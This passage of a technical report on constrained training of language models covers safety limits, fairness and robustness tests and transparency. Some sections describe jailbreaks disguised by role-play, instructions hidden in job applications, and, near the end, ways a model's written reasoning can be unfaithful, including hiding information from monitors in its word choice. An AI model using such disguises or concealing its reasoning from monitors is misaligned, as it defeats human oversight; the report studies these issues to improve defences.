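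The Safe RLHF rows show that a harm rate means little unless the prompts and the judge are reported with it. GPT-4 rated about half the answers of a published Safe RLHF model unsafe here, whereas annotators in the original study judged 2.45% of their final model's answers harmful.

### Limiting the worst outcomes

A developer can also limit the average cost of the worst answers, for example the worst 5%. The standard measure of this is conditional value at risk (CVaR). If 95 answers out of 100 have a cost of −5 and five have a cost of +20, the average cost is −3.75 but the CVaR at 5% is 20. A model with these costs would meet a limit of zero on the average but not on the CVaR. Low costs can still offset high ones within the worst 5%. If only one answer in 100 has a cost of +20 and the rest have a cost of −5, the worst five average zero and the model meets the CVaR limit.

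Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, the instruction-tuned version from which training started. Imagine each model's answers in order from the cheapest to the costliest. If the trained model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any position in the order, its costs are lower in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Their method, RAD, uses a looser condition:

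$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q)\big)\, dq \ \ge\ \kappa$$

Here $Q(q)$ is the cost at position $q$, so $Q(0.95)$ is the cost that only the worst 5% of answers exceed. The weights $w(q)$ set how much each position matters, and $\kappa$ is the total improvement the developer requires.

This condition counts improvements but ignores deteriorations. Suppose the reference model's answers have five equally likely costs of −15, −10, 0, 5 and 20, and the trained model's have costs of −40, −35, −5, 5 and 30. The improvements are 25, 25, 5, 0 and 0, which average 11 with equal weights. The model therefore passes with $\kappa = 10$, even though the cost of its worst answers has risen from 20 to 30. If all the weight falls on the worst fifth, the improvement is zero and the model fails.

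Chittepu and colleagues allow for this in their guarantee. They prove that the chosen risk measure falls by at least $\kappa$ minus the weighted deteriorations, and report that the deteriorations typically approach zero by the end of training. A developer who relies on the guarantee should therefore measure them.

To train the model, they sample two answers per prompt and use the sampled costs to estimate the cost at each position in the order. An answer's reward is its helpfulness score plus a bonus for every position whose cost is at least as high as the answer's own, and a multiplier sets the size of the bonuses. They calculate the bonuses by treating the comparison as a transport problem, which means finding how to turn one distribution into the other at the lowest transport cost.

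Chittepu and colleagues tested seven sets of weights on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with three runs for each. Before this training, the cost model rated 55% of the model's answers safe. Safe RLHF raised the share to 93%. RAD reached 96% or 97% with four sets of weights, 94% with a fifth, 92% with equal weights and 88% with the weight around a single position. They write that RAD models consistently give a higher share of safe answers, but this overstates the results, since two of the seven sets scored below Safe RLHF. As with the rectified method, the cost model that judged the answers had also guided training.

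The version that put all its weight on the tail had the highest share of safe answers, 97%, and lower costs in the tail than Safe RLHF. It was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost, so a comparison by average cost would have favored Safe RLHF despite its worse tail.

GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts not used in training. RAD with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, winning 38% of comparisons and losing 40%. The best tail-weighted version won 30%, lost 21% and tied the rest. Weighting the tail more heavily therefore seems to matter more than comparing whole distributions.

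A limit set relative to a reference model also doesn't guarantee that the trained model is safe enough. The reference model gave unsafe answers 45% of the time, so a model can improve on it at every position and still be harmful far too often. If a rule sets an absolute level, the developer has to convert it to a value of $\kappa$ for the reference model, and do so again whenever the reference model changes.

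Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, let the operator choose how cautious a model should be by setting a risk level after training. During training, each prompt comes with a randomly chosen risk level, such as 10%, and the model learns to improve the worst 10% of its answers to that prompt. In tests on models with 70 million, 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters, one adjustable model could closely match separate models trained for single levels. Writing the risk level into the prompt controlled the model less reliably than feeding it into selected parameters.

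The method maximises performance in the tail and sets no threshold, so it is not constrained training. It also averages over prompts, so good results on some prompts can offset bad results on others. For compliance, each risk-level setting is in effect a different model, so a provider that tests only the most cautious setting has no evidence of how the model behaves when an operator selects another.

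### A limit and a multiplier for each training example

Hounie and colleagues set a limit for each training example and give each limit its own multiplier. Suppose one prompt is within its limit by 0.3 and a harder one exceeds its limit by 0.2. On average, the two are within their limits by 0.05, so a single shared multiplier would fall and training would enforce the limits less strongly on both prompts. With separate multipliers and a step size of 1, the harder prompt's multiplier rises by 0.2 each time the prompt appears in a batch, while the easier prompt's stays at zero. This requires storing one extra number per example. In the one task where Hounie and colleagues compared running times, separate multipliers did not slow training noticeably.

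They tried the method on three tasks. In the first, a model ranks passages by relevance before another system reads them. The objective is to prefer shorter passages, and for every query the relevant passage must score higher than each irrelevant one by a set margin. In the second, an assistant decides whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. For each request, the correct choice must have a high enough probability and the wrong choices a low enough one. The third is the refusal task from the opening section, with a minimum probability of refusal for each unsafe prompt and a maximum for each safe one.

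The tail shrank in all three. The table gives the average violation among the worst 5% of test examples, on a different scale for each task:

| Task | Size of model | Fixed penalty | Average limit | Limit for each example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering passages | About 150 million parameters | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Deciding on tool use | About 1 billion | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

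Compared with the average limit, the violations fell by 98%, 48% and 71%. None reached zero, so some test examples still broke their limits.

The full results for ordering passages do not support what Hounie and colleagues also claim, that larger fixed penalties leave large violations mostly unchanged. As the penalty weight rose from 0.1 to 10, the average violation in the tail fell from 224 to 21. That was still about ten times as large as with individual limits, and the model ranked the relevant passage lower than the model with individual limits did.

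Strong results on one type of request also offset weak results on another. In the tool task, Llama-3.2-1B trained under an average limit scored 87 out of 100 at recognising requests it could not fulfil, but only 60 at knowing when to ask a follow-up question. With individual limits, it scored 79 and 77. These are F1 scores, which fall when the model misses cases or raises false alarms.

In this test, individual limits and a strict average limit made the 7-billion-parameter model about equally safe, but the model with individual limits was more helpful. With individual limits, the model refused 99.8% of dangerous prompts, and a cost model rated 96.6% of its answers to a second set of prompts harmless. With the average limit, the figures were 100% and 96.4%. On ordinary instructions, GPT-5.1 preferred the answers of the model with individual limits to those of the starting model in 45.0% of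 comparisons, against 41.2% for the model with the average limit.

Hounie and colleagues measured the refusal rate by counting answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so an answer that apologised and then gave the harmful instructions would also have counted. The limit they set applies to the average log probability per token of a set refusal text, not to the refusal rate. With a limit of −0.24, one of the values they tried, a token of the refusal has a typical probability of 79%, but a ten-token refusal has a probability of only 9%. The model can also refuse in other words, and the trained models usually did refuse.

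Each individual limit also applies to a single training example, so a new prompt has no multiplier. When Hounie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the dataset from Safe RLHF, individual limits changed the results on training prompts but hardly changed those on test prompts. They then built a different dataset, keeping only examples on which more than two annotators had agreed unanimously. The safety results above come from that second dataset.

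### When training relaxes a limit

Some individual limits are impossible to meet, perhaps because an annotator chose the wrong label or because a prompt is ambiguous. The multiplier for such an example would grow without end and distort the rest of training. Hounie and colleagues therefore allow training to loosen a limit at a price. The limit for an example becomes

$$\ell(x,y) \le \varepsilon + u(x,y)$$

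where $\varepsilon$ is the original threshold and $u$ is the relaxation, and training adds $\beta\, \mathbb{E}[u^2]$ to the loss. The developer chooses $\beta$, the price of relaxing. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in RLHF.) Because the price applies to the square, ten relaxations of 0.1 cost a tenth as much as one relaxation of 1.0. The method therefore discourages large violations more than small ones. A rule that simply exempted 1% of prompts would ignore how badly those prompts broke the limit. Resilient constrained learning does the same for average limits.

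Nobody has to choose $u$ for each example. When training settles,

$$u = \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}$$

so the examples under the most pressure receive the largest relaxations. With $\beta = 10$, an example with a multiplier of 4 has its limit loosened by 0.2. With $\beta = 20$ and the same multiplier, the relaxation is 0.1.

In the safety task, a lower price made the model more helpful and much less safe:

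| Limits | Dangerous prompts refused | Answers rated harmless | Comparisons won against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not relaxed | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Relaxed, $\beta = 20$ | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| Relaxed, $\beta = 10$ | 49.3% | 61.2% | 48.4% |
| Relaxed, $\beta = 5$ | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |

With the lowest penalty, the model was as helpful as the starting model, but the cost model rated more than half of its answers harmful. Relaxed individual limits were also not clearly better than an average limit. With a moderately strict average limit, the model refused 70% of the time, gave harmless answers 88% of the time and won 44.2% of comparisons.

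If the law requires a certain level, relaxing the limit in training does not change the requirement. Suppose the provider of the screening assistant caps the chance of overlooking a required qualification at 2% for every application, and Polish applications are harder for the model than English ones. Training with relaxation might settle at 2% for English applications and 7% for Polish ones. The provider could truthfully write that the assistant meets all its limits, meaning the relaxed ones, while Polish applicants face more than three times the permitted error rate. Training relaxes the limits for the inputs on which the model does worst, and these may come from the people a rule protects.

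Relaxation suits duties with no fixed level, such as making a system "as resilient as possible". For a fixed requirement, it is most useful for diagnosis. The provider can list the examples with the largest relaxations and look for wrong labels, missing training data or a badly chosen measure. If the limit is right and the model still can't meet it, the provider needs a better model, an additional safeguard or a narrower use. The provider should still test the finished system against the original limit $\varepsilon$, not the relaxed limit $\varepsilon + u$.

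### Limits on a model with fixed weights

Retraining is expensive, and a developer may need different limits for different customers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the average limit of Safe RLHF but leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its method, LARA, calculates the multiplier $\lambda$ from a small sample of the model's scored answers, as Huang and colleagues do before training. The model then writes several answers to each prompt, and the system delivers the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$.

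On Llama-3.2-3B, the calculated multiplier was 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The researchers found the same pattern on Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The calculation applies to complete answers. For methods that steer the model token by token, the researchers describe the multiplier as a heuristic.

Safe RLHF still gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety on Llama-3.2-3B, according to both GPT-4o-mini and separate reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed with the multiplier. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but it means the main evidence for the multiplier's effect comes from the learned reward and cost models.

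With LARA, a provider can tighten a limit by recalculating one number. The protection depends on the selection step, so anyone who runs the model without that step gets the original model. Each reply also takes several times as much computing, and the system can choose only among the answers the model writes. If a model answers a prompt harmfully 90% of the time, there is a 43% chance that eight independent answers are all harmful, in which case changing the multiplier cannot lead to a safe reply.

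## Fairness between groups and robustness to changed or hostile inputs

A limit on harm applies to a model's answers, whereas limits on fairness and robustness usually apply to how much those answers change when the input changes in a particular way. For example, the screening assistant should not recommend Peter for an interview and reject Petra when their applications are otherwise identical. Nor should it recommend a weak applicant it would otherwise reject because someone hid an instruction in the application.

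### The shared form

Write $x$ for an input and $\rho(x)$ for its changed version. Chamon and Ribeiro limit the average change in the output:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\phi(x)\,\|\,\phi(\rho(x))\big)\Big] \le c$$

Here $\phi(x)$ stands for the probabilities the model gives its possible outputs, and the KL divergence measures how much they change. For fairness, $\rho$ changes a protected attribute such as gender, and for robustness, it rewords the input or adds an attack. For gender, the pointwise version of this limit is close to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision about a person would have been the same if they had belonged to another group.

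This form requires the two outputs to match but not to be right. An assistant that rejects every applicant satisfies it perfectly. For robustness, Chamon and Ribeiro therefore limit the loss on attacked inputs instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathfrak{A}}\big[\ell(\phi(x),y)\big] \le c$$

where $\mathfrak{A}$ is a population of attacked inputs and $y$ is the correct output for each. To meet this limit, a model has to be mostly right under attack.

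Group fairness, by contrast, compares averages across different groups of people. The assistant in the earlier example ignored applicants' sex, so it would pass any test that changed only their sex, yet it recommended 31% of women and 38% of men.

Constraints on individual records also help the provider identify people who are hard to treat consistently. In Chamon and Ribeiro's income experiment, each record had its own multiplier, which was larger when it was harder to make the prediction for that record insensitive to gender. Non-white people, people born outside the United States and married people were markedly more common among the 20% of records with the largest multipliers.

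Changing someone's gender in a table of records means changing one entry, but a job application may also contain pronouns, a women's football team and a period of maternity leave. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes creating plausible counterfactual inputs as a key challenge, and notes that researchers generally cannot validate the causal model behind them. Replacing "Peter" with "Petra" tests whether the assistant reacts to the name, but not whether it marks down career breaks, which could put women at a disadvantage even if names never affected its recommendations.

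### Fairness limits on a reward model

If the people who compare answers are prejudiced, a reward model can learn their prejudice and pass it on to the language model. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, therefore place the fairness limits on the reward model. Their method, FARO, starts from pairs of answers of which people preferred one, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$. For each group $i$, it averages the probability that the reward model gives to the preferred answer:

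$$q_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\ \big|\ S = i\,\big]$$

where $S$ is a sensitive attribute such as gender. The developer then picks one of three limits:

- **Demographic parity:** $q_i$ may differ between groups by at most a set tolerance.
- **Equalised odds:** the same limit applies separately to the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** the same limit applies among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

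The third name is misleading. The limit compares different people of the same age and does not change anyone's gender, so it is a conditional form of group fairness.

The term "demographic parity" can also mislead. In hiring, it usually means that groups receive favourable decisions at similar rates. In FARO, it means the reward model predicts people's preferences about equally well for each group. Suppose annotators prefer a report recommending an interview when the applicant is a man, but one recommending rejection when the applicant is an equally good woman. A reward model that gives the preferred report a probability of 80% in both cases has a gap of zero. If the reference model writes each report half the time and $\beta = 1$, the ideal model after RLHF recommends interviews for 80% of the men and 20% of the women.

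### How FARO trains

FARO adds the fairness limits to the usual reward-model loss and gives each a Lagrange multiplier. To reduce the number of limits, Choi and colleagues compare each group only with a reference group instead of with every other group. For example, three genders and three kinds of employment status make nine combined groups, which need eight comparisons instead of 36. This loosens the guarantee, because two groups that are each within 2 percentage points of the reference group can be 4 points apart.

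Training alternates between the reward model and the multipliers:

1. With the multipliers fixed, the trainer starts a reward model from random parameters and trains it until the loss almost stops falling.
2. The trainer measures the gaps and updates the multipliers, none of which may exceed a ceiling $R$.
3. After $T$ rounds, the trainer averages the parameters of all $T$ reward models and keeps the result.

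### What FARO's theorems establish

The first result is a certificate for the averaged reward model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it exceeds its fairness tolerances by no more than

$$\rho + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{R}{\sqrt{T}}\right) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right)$$

where $\rho$ now stands for the error left by incomplete training in each round, and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. More computing reduces the first two terms, but only more data reduces the third. If the unstated constant is 1 and $\delta$ is 5%, a smallest group of 100 comparisons leaves a margin of 17 percentage points, and one of 10,000 leaves 1.7. The certificate is therefore weakest for small minorities.

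The proof also assumes convexity, which neural networks lack. Without it, averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can produce a network that behaves like none of them. Another step fails even for simple models. Choi and colleagues measure gaps in average probability and state that these are at least as large as the gaps in actual rankings. But if the reward model gives the preferred answer a probability of 51% for every pair in one group and 49% for every pair in another, the probability gap is 2 points, while the model ranks every pair correctly in the first group and none in the second.

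The second result concerns the language model. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference between groups in the model's behaviour, and developers fine-tune the same reference model with the same $\beta$, then according to the theorem

$$\Delta(\pi^{\text{fair}}) \le \Delta(\pi^{\text{plain}}) + \varepsilon_T$$

where "fair" and "plain" refer to reward models trained with and without fairness limits, and $\varepsilon_T$ combines the first two terms of the certificate. This is a comparison and sets no maximum. If the plain reward model leads to a gap of 30 points, the theorem allows the fair one to lead to the same gap.

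Even the comparison rests on the claim that a reward model with a smaller gap always produces a language model with a smaller gap, which is not true in general. In the hiring example, the reward model that favoured recommending men by 80% and rejecting women by 80% had no gap, but the assistant's rates differed by 60 points. Suppose another reward model treats men the same way but scores recommending and rejecting women equally. Its gap is 30 points, but the assistant would recommend 80% of men and 50% of women, a difference of only 30 points. The proofs do not support Choi and colleagues' description of their results as an end-to-end fairness guarantee.

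They also bound how far fine-tuning can increase unfairness:

$$\Delta(\pi_\beta) \le \Delta(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

If a reference model has a gap of 3 points, a drift of only 0.02 could widen it to 23 points. At a drift of 0.5, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any gap.

### FARO's experiments

On US census employment data, the demographic-parity version cut the gap between groups from 3.7 points to 0.7. The initial gap had an uncertainty of 2.6 points, so the size of the reduction is unclear. Accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 87.7% for an unconstrained classifier.

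Choi and colleagues then trained reward models on PRISM, a set of answer comparisons grouped by sociodemographic attributes, for three small language models. They tested them on BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some BBQ questions lack the information needed for an answer, so picking a person instead of "unknown" can reveal a stereotype. The table gives the bias score on those questions, where zero means no measured bias:

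| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Every version reduced the score. Accuracy on these questions fell by at most 1.3 points, and for Phi-3-Mini it rose by up to 4.4 points. However, the comparison is with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on PRISM without fairness limits, so some of the improvement may come from the PRISM data rather than the limits.

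In a second test, the reward model picked one of ten answers to prompts that mention people from many social groups. For Gemma, the chosen answers had 19% to 46% of the toxicity of answers taken directly from Gemma, depending on the fairness limit. For the other two models, they had 91% to 99.5%. Lower toxicity is useful but is not evidence of equal treatment, because answers about every group can become politer while one group still gets worse advice.

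Both tests used the reward model to choose among answers, not to train a language model with RLHF. The main benchmark results therefore do not show whether a language model fine-tuned with the reward model would inherit its fairness.

### Measuring group differences in free text

Written advice is harder for an auditor to compare than yes-or-no decisions, which can simply be counted, and a chatbot may give the same person different advice on two occasions. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore requires similar behaviour on the task instead of identical text. It also acknowledges that the relevant behaviours have no general form, so a developer cannot train directly on that definition.

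*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes FiSCo, a test of whether a model's answers differ more between groups than within them. The auditor sends the model the same question with different names, for example ten men's and ten women's. Another language model splits each answer into claims and checks which of them the other answers support. The similarity of two answers is the share of their combined claims that the other answer supports. If each answer makes five claims, and the second supports four of the first's while the first supports three of the second's, the similarity is 7 out of 10.

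Ten answers per group give 100 pairs between the groups and 90 pairs within them. Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, then gives

$$t = \frac{\bar{S}_{\text{between}} - \bar{S}_{\text{within}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2/N_1 + \sigma_2^2/N_2}}$$

where $\bar{S}$ is an average similarity, $\sigma^2$ a variance and $N$ a number of pairs. If answers to men and women are less similar to each other than answers within each group, $t$ is negative. FiSCo flags the question when the difference is significant at the 5% level.

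The within-group comparison is an improvement because it accounts for the model's ordinary randomness. But the t-test treats the 190 similarities as independent, although they come from only 20 answers and each answer appears in 19 of them, so the resulting significance level may be wrong. An auditor could check it by shuffling the group labels among the 20 answers many times and counting how often the shuffled labels produce a difference as large as the one observed.

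Xu and colleagues tested FiSCo on answers whose correct grouping they knew. It matched that grouping 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the next-best method and about 50% for measures of toxicity and sentiment. Most answers contained nothing offensive, so those measures had little to detect. But the test was easier than detecting real gender bias. In one case, the woman was a recent graduate and the man was middle-aged with over ten years' experience, so good advice would have differed regardless of gender.

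Across nine models from 2024 or earlier, FiSCo flagged gender differences in 5% (Claude 3 Sonnet) to 32% (Llama 3 8B) of prompts, and race differences in 10% to 37%. At a 5% significance level, the test should flag about 5% of prompts even for a perfectly fair model, so the lowest figure is not evidence of bias, but the higher ones probably are. A flag does not show that anyone got worse advice. Pension advice, for example, should differ between a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old, so people have to judge whether a flagged difference is justified.

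### Limits on the effect of rewording

Several groups have written robustness to rewording as a constraint on a language model, but few have enforced a meaningful threshold. The most explicit case is a detector of invented facts. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, train a small language model to judge whether a document supports a claim. They translate each example into French and back to obtain a rewording, then impose two limits:

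$$J(\hat{y}, \hat{y}_p) \le \epsilon_1, \qquad \mathrm{CE}(y, \hat{y}_p) \le \epsilon_2$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the detector's probability that the document supports the original claim, $\hat{y}_p$ is its probability for the reworded claim, and $y$ is the correct answer. $J$ is a symmetric version of the KL divergence. If the probability drops from 90% to 80%, $J$ is about 0.04. The second limit uses cross-entropy to keep the prediction for the reworded claim correct as well as consistent.

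Averaged over 11 tests, the detector's F1 score was 79.7 with both limits and adjustable multipliers. It was 78.4 with the first limit alone, 77.4 with the second alone and 77.3 with both terms at fixed weights. The best earlier detector scored 78.5. When Lin and colleagues translated through Spanish instead of French, the score fell to 78.4, so the lead over earlier work depends on the choice of language. They report only one result with fixed weights, and a better weight might have matched the adjustable multipliers.

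Lin and colleagues set both thresholds to zero, so the multipliers can never fall and the method works as a growing penalty, like rectified policy optimization. They also do not report how often rewording changes the detector's judgement on test data. The experiment shows that consistency training can improve accuracy, but a provider could not cite it to show that a stated robustness limit holds.

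*KItCAT* (2026), a method for teaching language models new facts, uses a constraint only in its derivation. The derivation starts with a limit $\epsilon$ on how much predictions may change on average when someone corrupts the text without changing its meaning. It then sets the constraint's multiplier to 1 and drops $\epsilon$, which leaves a fixed penalty.

A constraint can also control the rewording instead of the model. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, look for rewordings that cause the worst answers. Instead of writing new sentences, they disturb the model's internal representation of a question. They make the disturbance $\delta$ as large as possible while keeping the meaning roughly the same:

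$$\max_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathcal{J}_\delta - \mathcal{J}_0| \le \epsilon$$

where $\mathcal{J}_0$ and $\mathcal{J}_\delta$ are the losses on the correct answer before and after the disturbance. A multiplier enforces this limit, and the language model then learns to answer well despite the disturbance.

Fu and Barez tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 100 questions, each with ten rewordings that people had checked. On the worst rewording of each question, the trained models' win rate against GPT-4 was 0.5 to 4 percentage points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. This is a modest gain on real rewordings. The threshold $\epsilon$ limits only the size of the disturbance, and no threshold applies to the quality of the final model's answers.

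*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) points out that in longer answers, a penalty on the whole answer can dilute a local failure. If two 200-token reports differ only where one has "recommend" and the other "reject", a divergence of 4 at that token averages only 0.02 across the report, even though the applicant's result has reversed. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) describes its penalty on each token as a practical substitute that does not certify the final answer.

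### Training against sampled attacks

Most training against attacks uses penalties without a threshold. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the standard objective as the sum of a loss on attacked prompts and a loss on ordinary ones. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, match behaviour more directly. They collect harmful requests that the model refuses when asked plainly but answers when they are disguised by role-play or added text. They then train the model to give the disguised request the same refusal it gave to the plain one.

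On one test set, this cut the attacks' success rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two test sets, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, and the model answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. A gentler version, which matched the model's internal activations, let 38.1% of attacks succeed but answered 88.3% of those harmless requests. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the responses, checking only whether the model had refused. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe if its original behaviour is bad, so they kept only requests that it had first refused.

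A constraint on attacked inputs would add a threshold to such training, but it would cover only the population $\mathfrak{A}$ from which the developer draws attacks. Suppose the provider trains the screening assistant on three kinds of hidden instruction and limits the average rise in an applicant's chance of recommendation to 2 points. A fourth kind could raise that chance by 50 points without affecting the measured average. The provider also decides how often each kind appears in $\mathfrak{A}$. If one kind causes a rise of 15 points but makes up a tenth of the sample, and the others cause none, the average rise is 1.5 points, which is within the limit.

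The choice of test attacks matters as much as the choice of training attacks. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on 100 others disguised in the same format. This shows that the defence carries over to new requests, but not whether it carries over to new disguises. Irpan and colleagues tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar attacks, so their result is better evidence of wider protection. In Chamon and Ribeiro's image experiment, a classifier that was right on 93.5% of ordinary test images got every one wrong after slight changes to the pixels. They trained against a weak, five-step attack and tested against a 50-step version with ten restarts, which is a harder test but uses the same kind of attack.

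Some protection extends beyond the training samples. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) disturbed a model's internal states while training it on 66 statements about personality. Five types of attack then almost never succeeded, although this training included no harmful material. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that the artificial attacks used in earlier methods are too uniform to represent the variety of real ones. Pandit and colleagues note that safety training in general often struggles against varied attacks and against attackers who adapt to it.

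Changes to a model can also invalidate earlier test results. Providers often compress a model before deployment to save money. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing 20% of the channels in part of an agent's network nearly destroyed its performance on a simulated shopping task. The paper defines a model as robust if its score after a random change is unlikely to be more than $\epsilon$ below the average score across such changes. A model that scores 80 before compression and 10 after every kind of compression meets that definition, so a provider should also compare the compressed model with the original.

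### From a fair reward model to a fair hiring outcome

There are several steps between a reward model and a hiring decision. Suppose the reward model meets its fairness limit and the assistant recommends 35% of women and 35% of men. If recruiters then interview 60% of the recommended men but only 45% of the recommended women, 21% of men and about 16% of women get an interview. The provider would need figures from each later step to show that applicants benefit.

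Each kind of result on fairness or robustness supports a narrower claim than compliance with the AI Act:

| Result | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model meets a group limit on new comparisons | It predicts preferences about equally well for each group | Whether those preferences are fair, and whom the assistant recommends |
| Changing names rarely changes a recommendation | Names have little direct influence | The effect of career breaks and other features that differ between groups |
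| FiSCo flags few prompts | Large differences in content are uncommon in the tested prompts | Smaller differences, and whether any difference harms a group |
| Rewording rarely changes the output | The assistant is stable under the tested rewordings | Whether its output is correct |
| Few attacks succeed | The assistant resists the tested attacks | Other attacks, and the security of the surrounding software |

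Time matters more for attacks than for the other rows. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle, but the attacks in $\mathfrak{A}$ date from before training. A provider that relies on a robustness result therefore has to add new kinds of attack to the test as they appear, and retrain the assistant if it no longer meets the limit.

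## Transparency and the risk of training a model to look transparent

Transparency is how much people can find out about a system, and in AI policy the word has at least four meanings: telling people that they are dealing with an AI, documenting the system, stating uncertainty and sources correctly, and showing reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer. Documentation is the provider's work, so constraints on the model's outputs can't produce it. Developers can write at least part of the other three as constraints. However, training a model to meet a constraint on its written reasoning can destroy the information about how it reached its answer, which the constraint is meant to protect.

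### Disclosure, confidence and citations

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. A permanent label on the screen meets most of this requirement without any training. The model's own answers matter when someone asks whether they are talking to a person, especially on the phone, where there is no label. A developer could require the model to say that it is an AI in at least 99.9% of such conversations. In June 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released RealityTest, a benchmark for these answers in five languages, in text and speech.

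Uncertainty is harder to measure. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true. A developer can group the statements by stated confidence and limit the average mismatch:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big| \le c$$

where $n_b$ is the number of statements in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose the screening assistant makes 1,000 statements about applicants' qualifications. It makes 600 of them with 90% confidence, and 85% of those are right. It makes the other 400 with 60% confidence, and 70% of those are right. The mismatches of 5 and 10 points average 7, so the assistant fails a limit of 5.

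An assistant that attached a confidence of 79% to every statement would pass with a mismatch of zero, because 79% of them are right. But the recruiter would not learn which ones to check. The developer therefore also needs an objective that rewards separating reliable statements from doubtful ones. One candidate is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. The constant 79% scores 0.166, and stating 85% for one group and 70% for the other scores 0.161. The best possible score depends on how hard the statements are to judge, so a sensible threshold is hard to choose.

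The developer would have to set a minimum for the share of citations that support their claims and another for the share of claims that have such a citation. An assistant that makes 20 claims and cites documents only for the five easiest could meet the first minimum with faultless citations and still leave 15 claims unsupported. During training, another model has to judge whether a citation supports its claim, and it makes mistakes, as the detector that Lin and colleagues trained did.

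In both cases, the developer can check the output against something outside the model, such as the applicant's real qualifications or the cited document. Developers can't check written reasoning this way, because researchers cannot yet reliably tell from a large network's internals how it reached an answer.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use monitors, often language models themselves, to search this text for signs of cheating or harmful plans. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

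*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out the conditions for a model's written reasoning to be useful for monitoring. The model must need the reasoning for difficult tasks, and people must be able to read it. It must be faithful, meaning it matches the computation the model performed. The monitor must also catch harmful behaviour, and more of it than it would by watching the model's actions alone.

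Readable reasoning is not necessarily faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the steps the answer needed, but leaves faithfulness to separate tests. Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful:

- **The model may settle on an answer and then invent a justification.** Testers can add a hint to the prompt and see whether the reasoning mentions it when it changes the answer.
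- **The text may only give the model room for computation that it does not describe.** Testers can alter the text and see whether performance falls as expected.
- **The model may hide information in its choice of words.** Testers can paraphrase the text and see whether performance drops.

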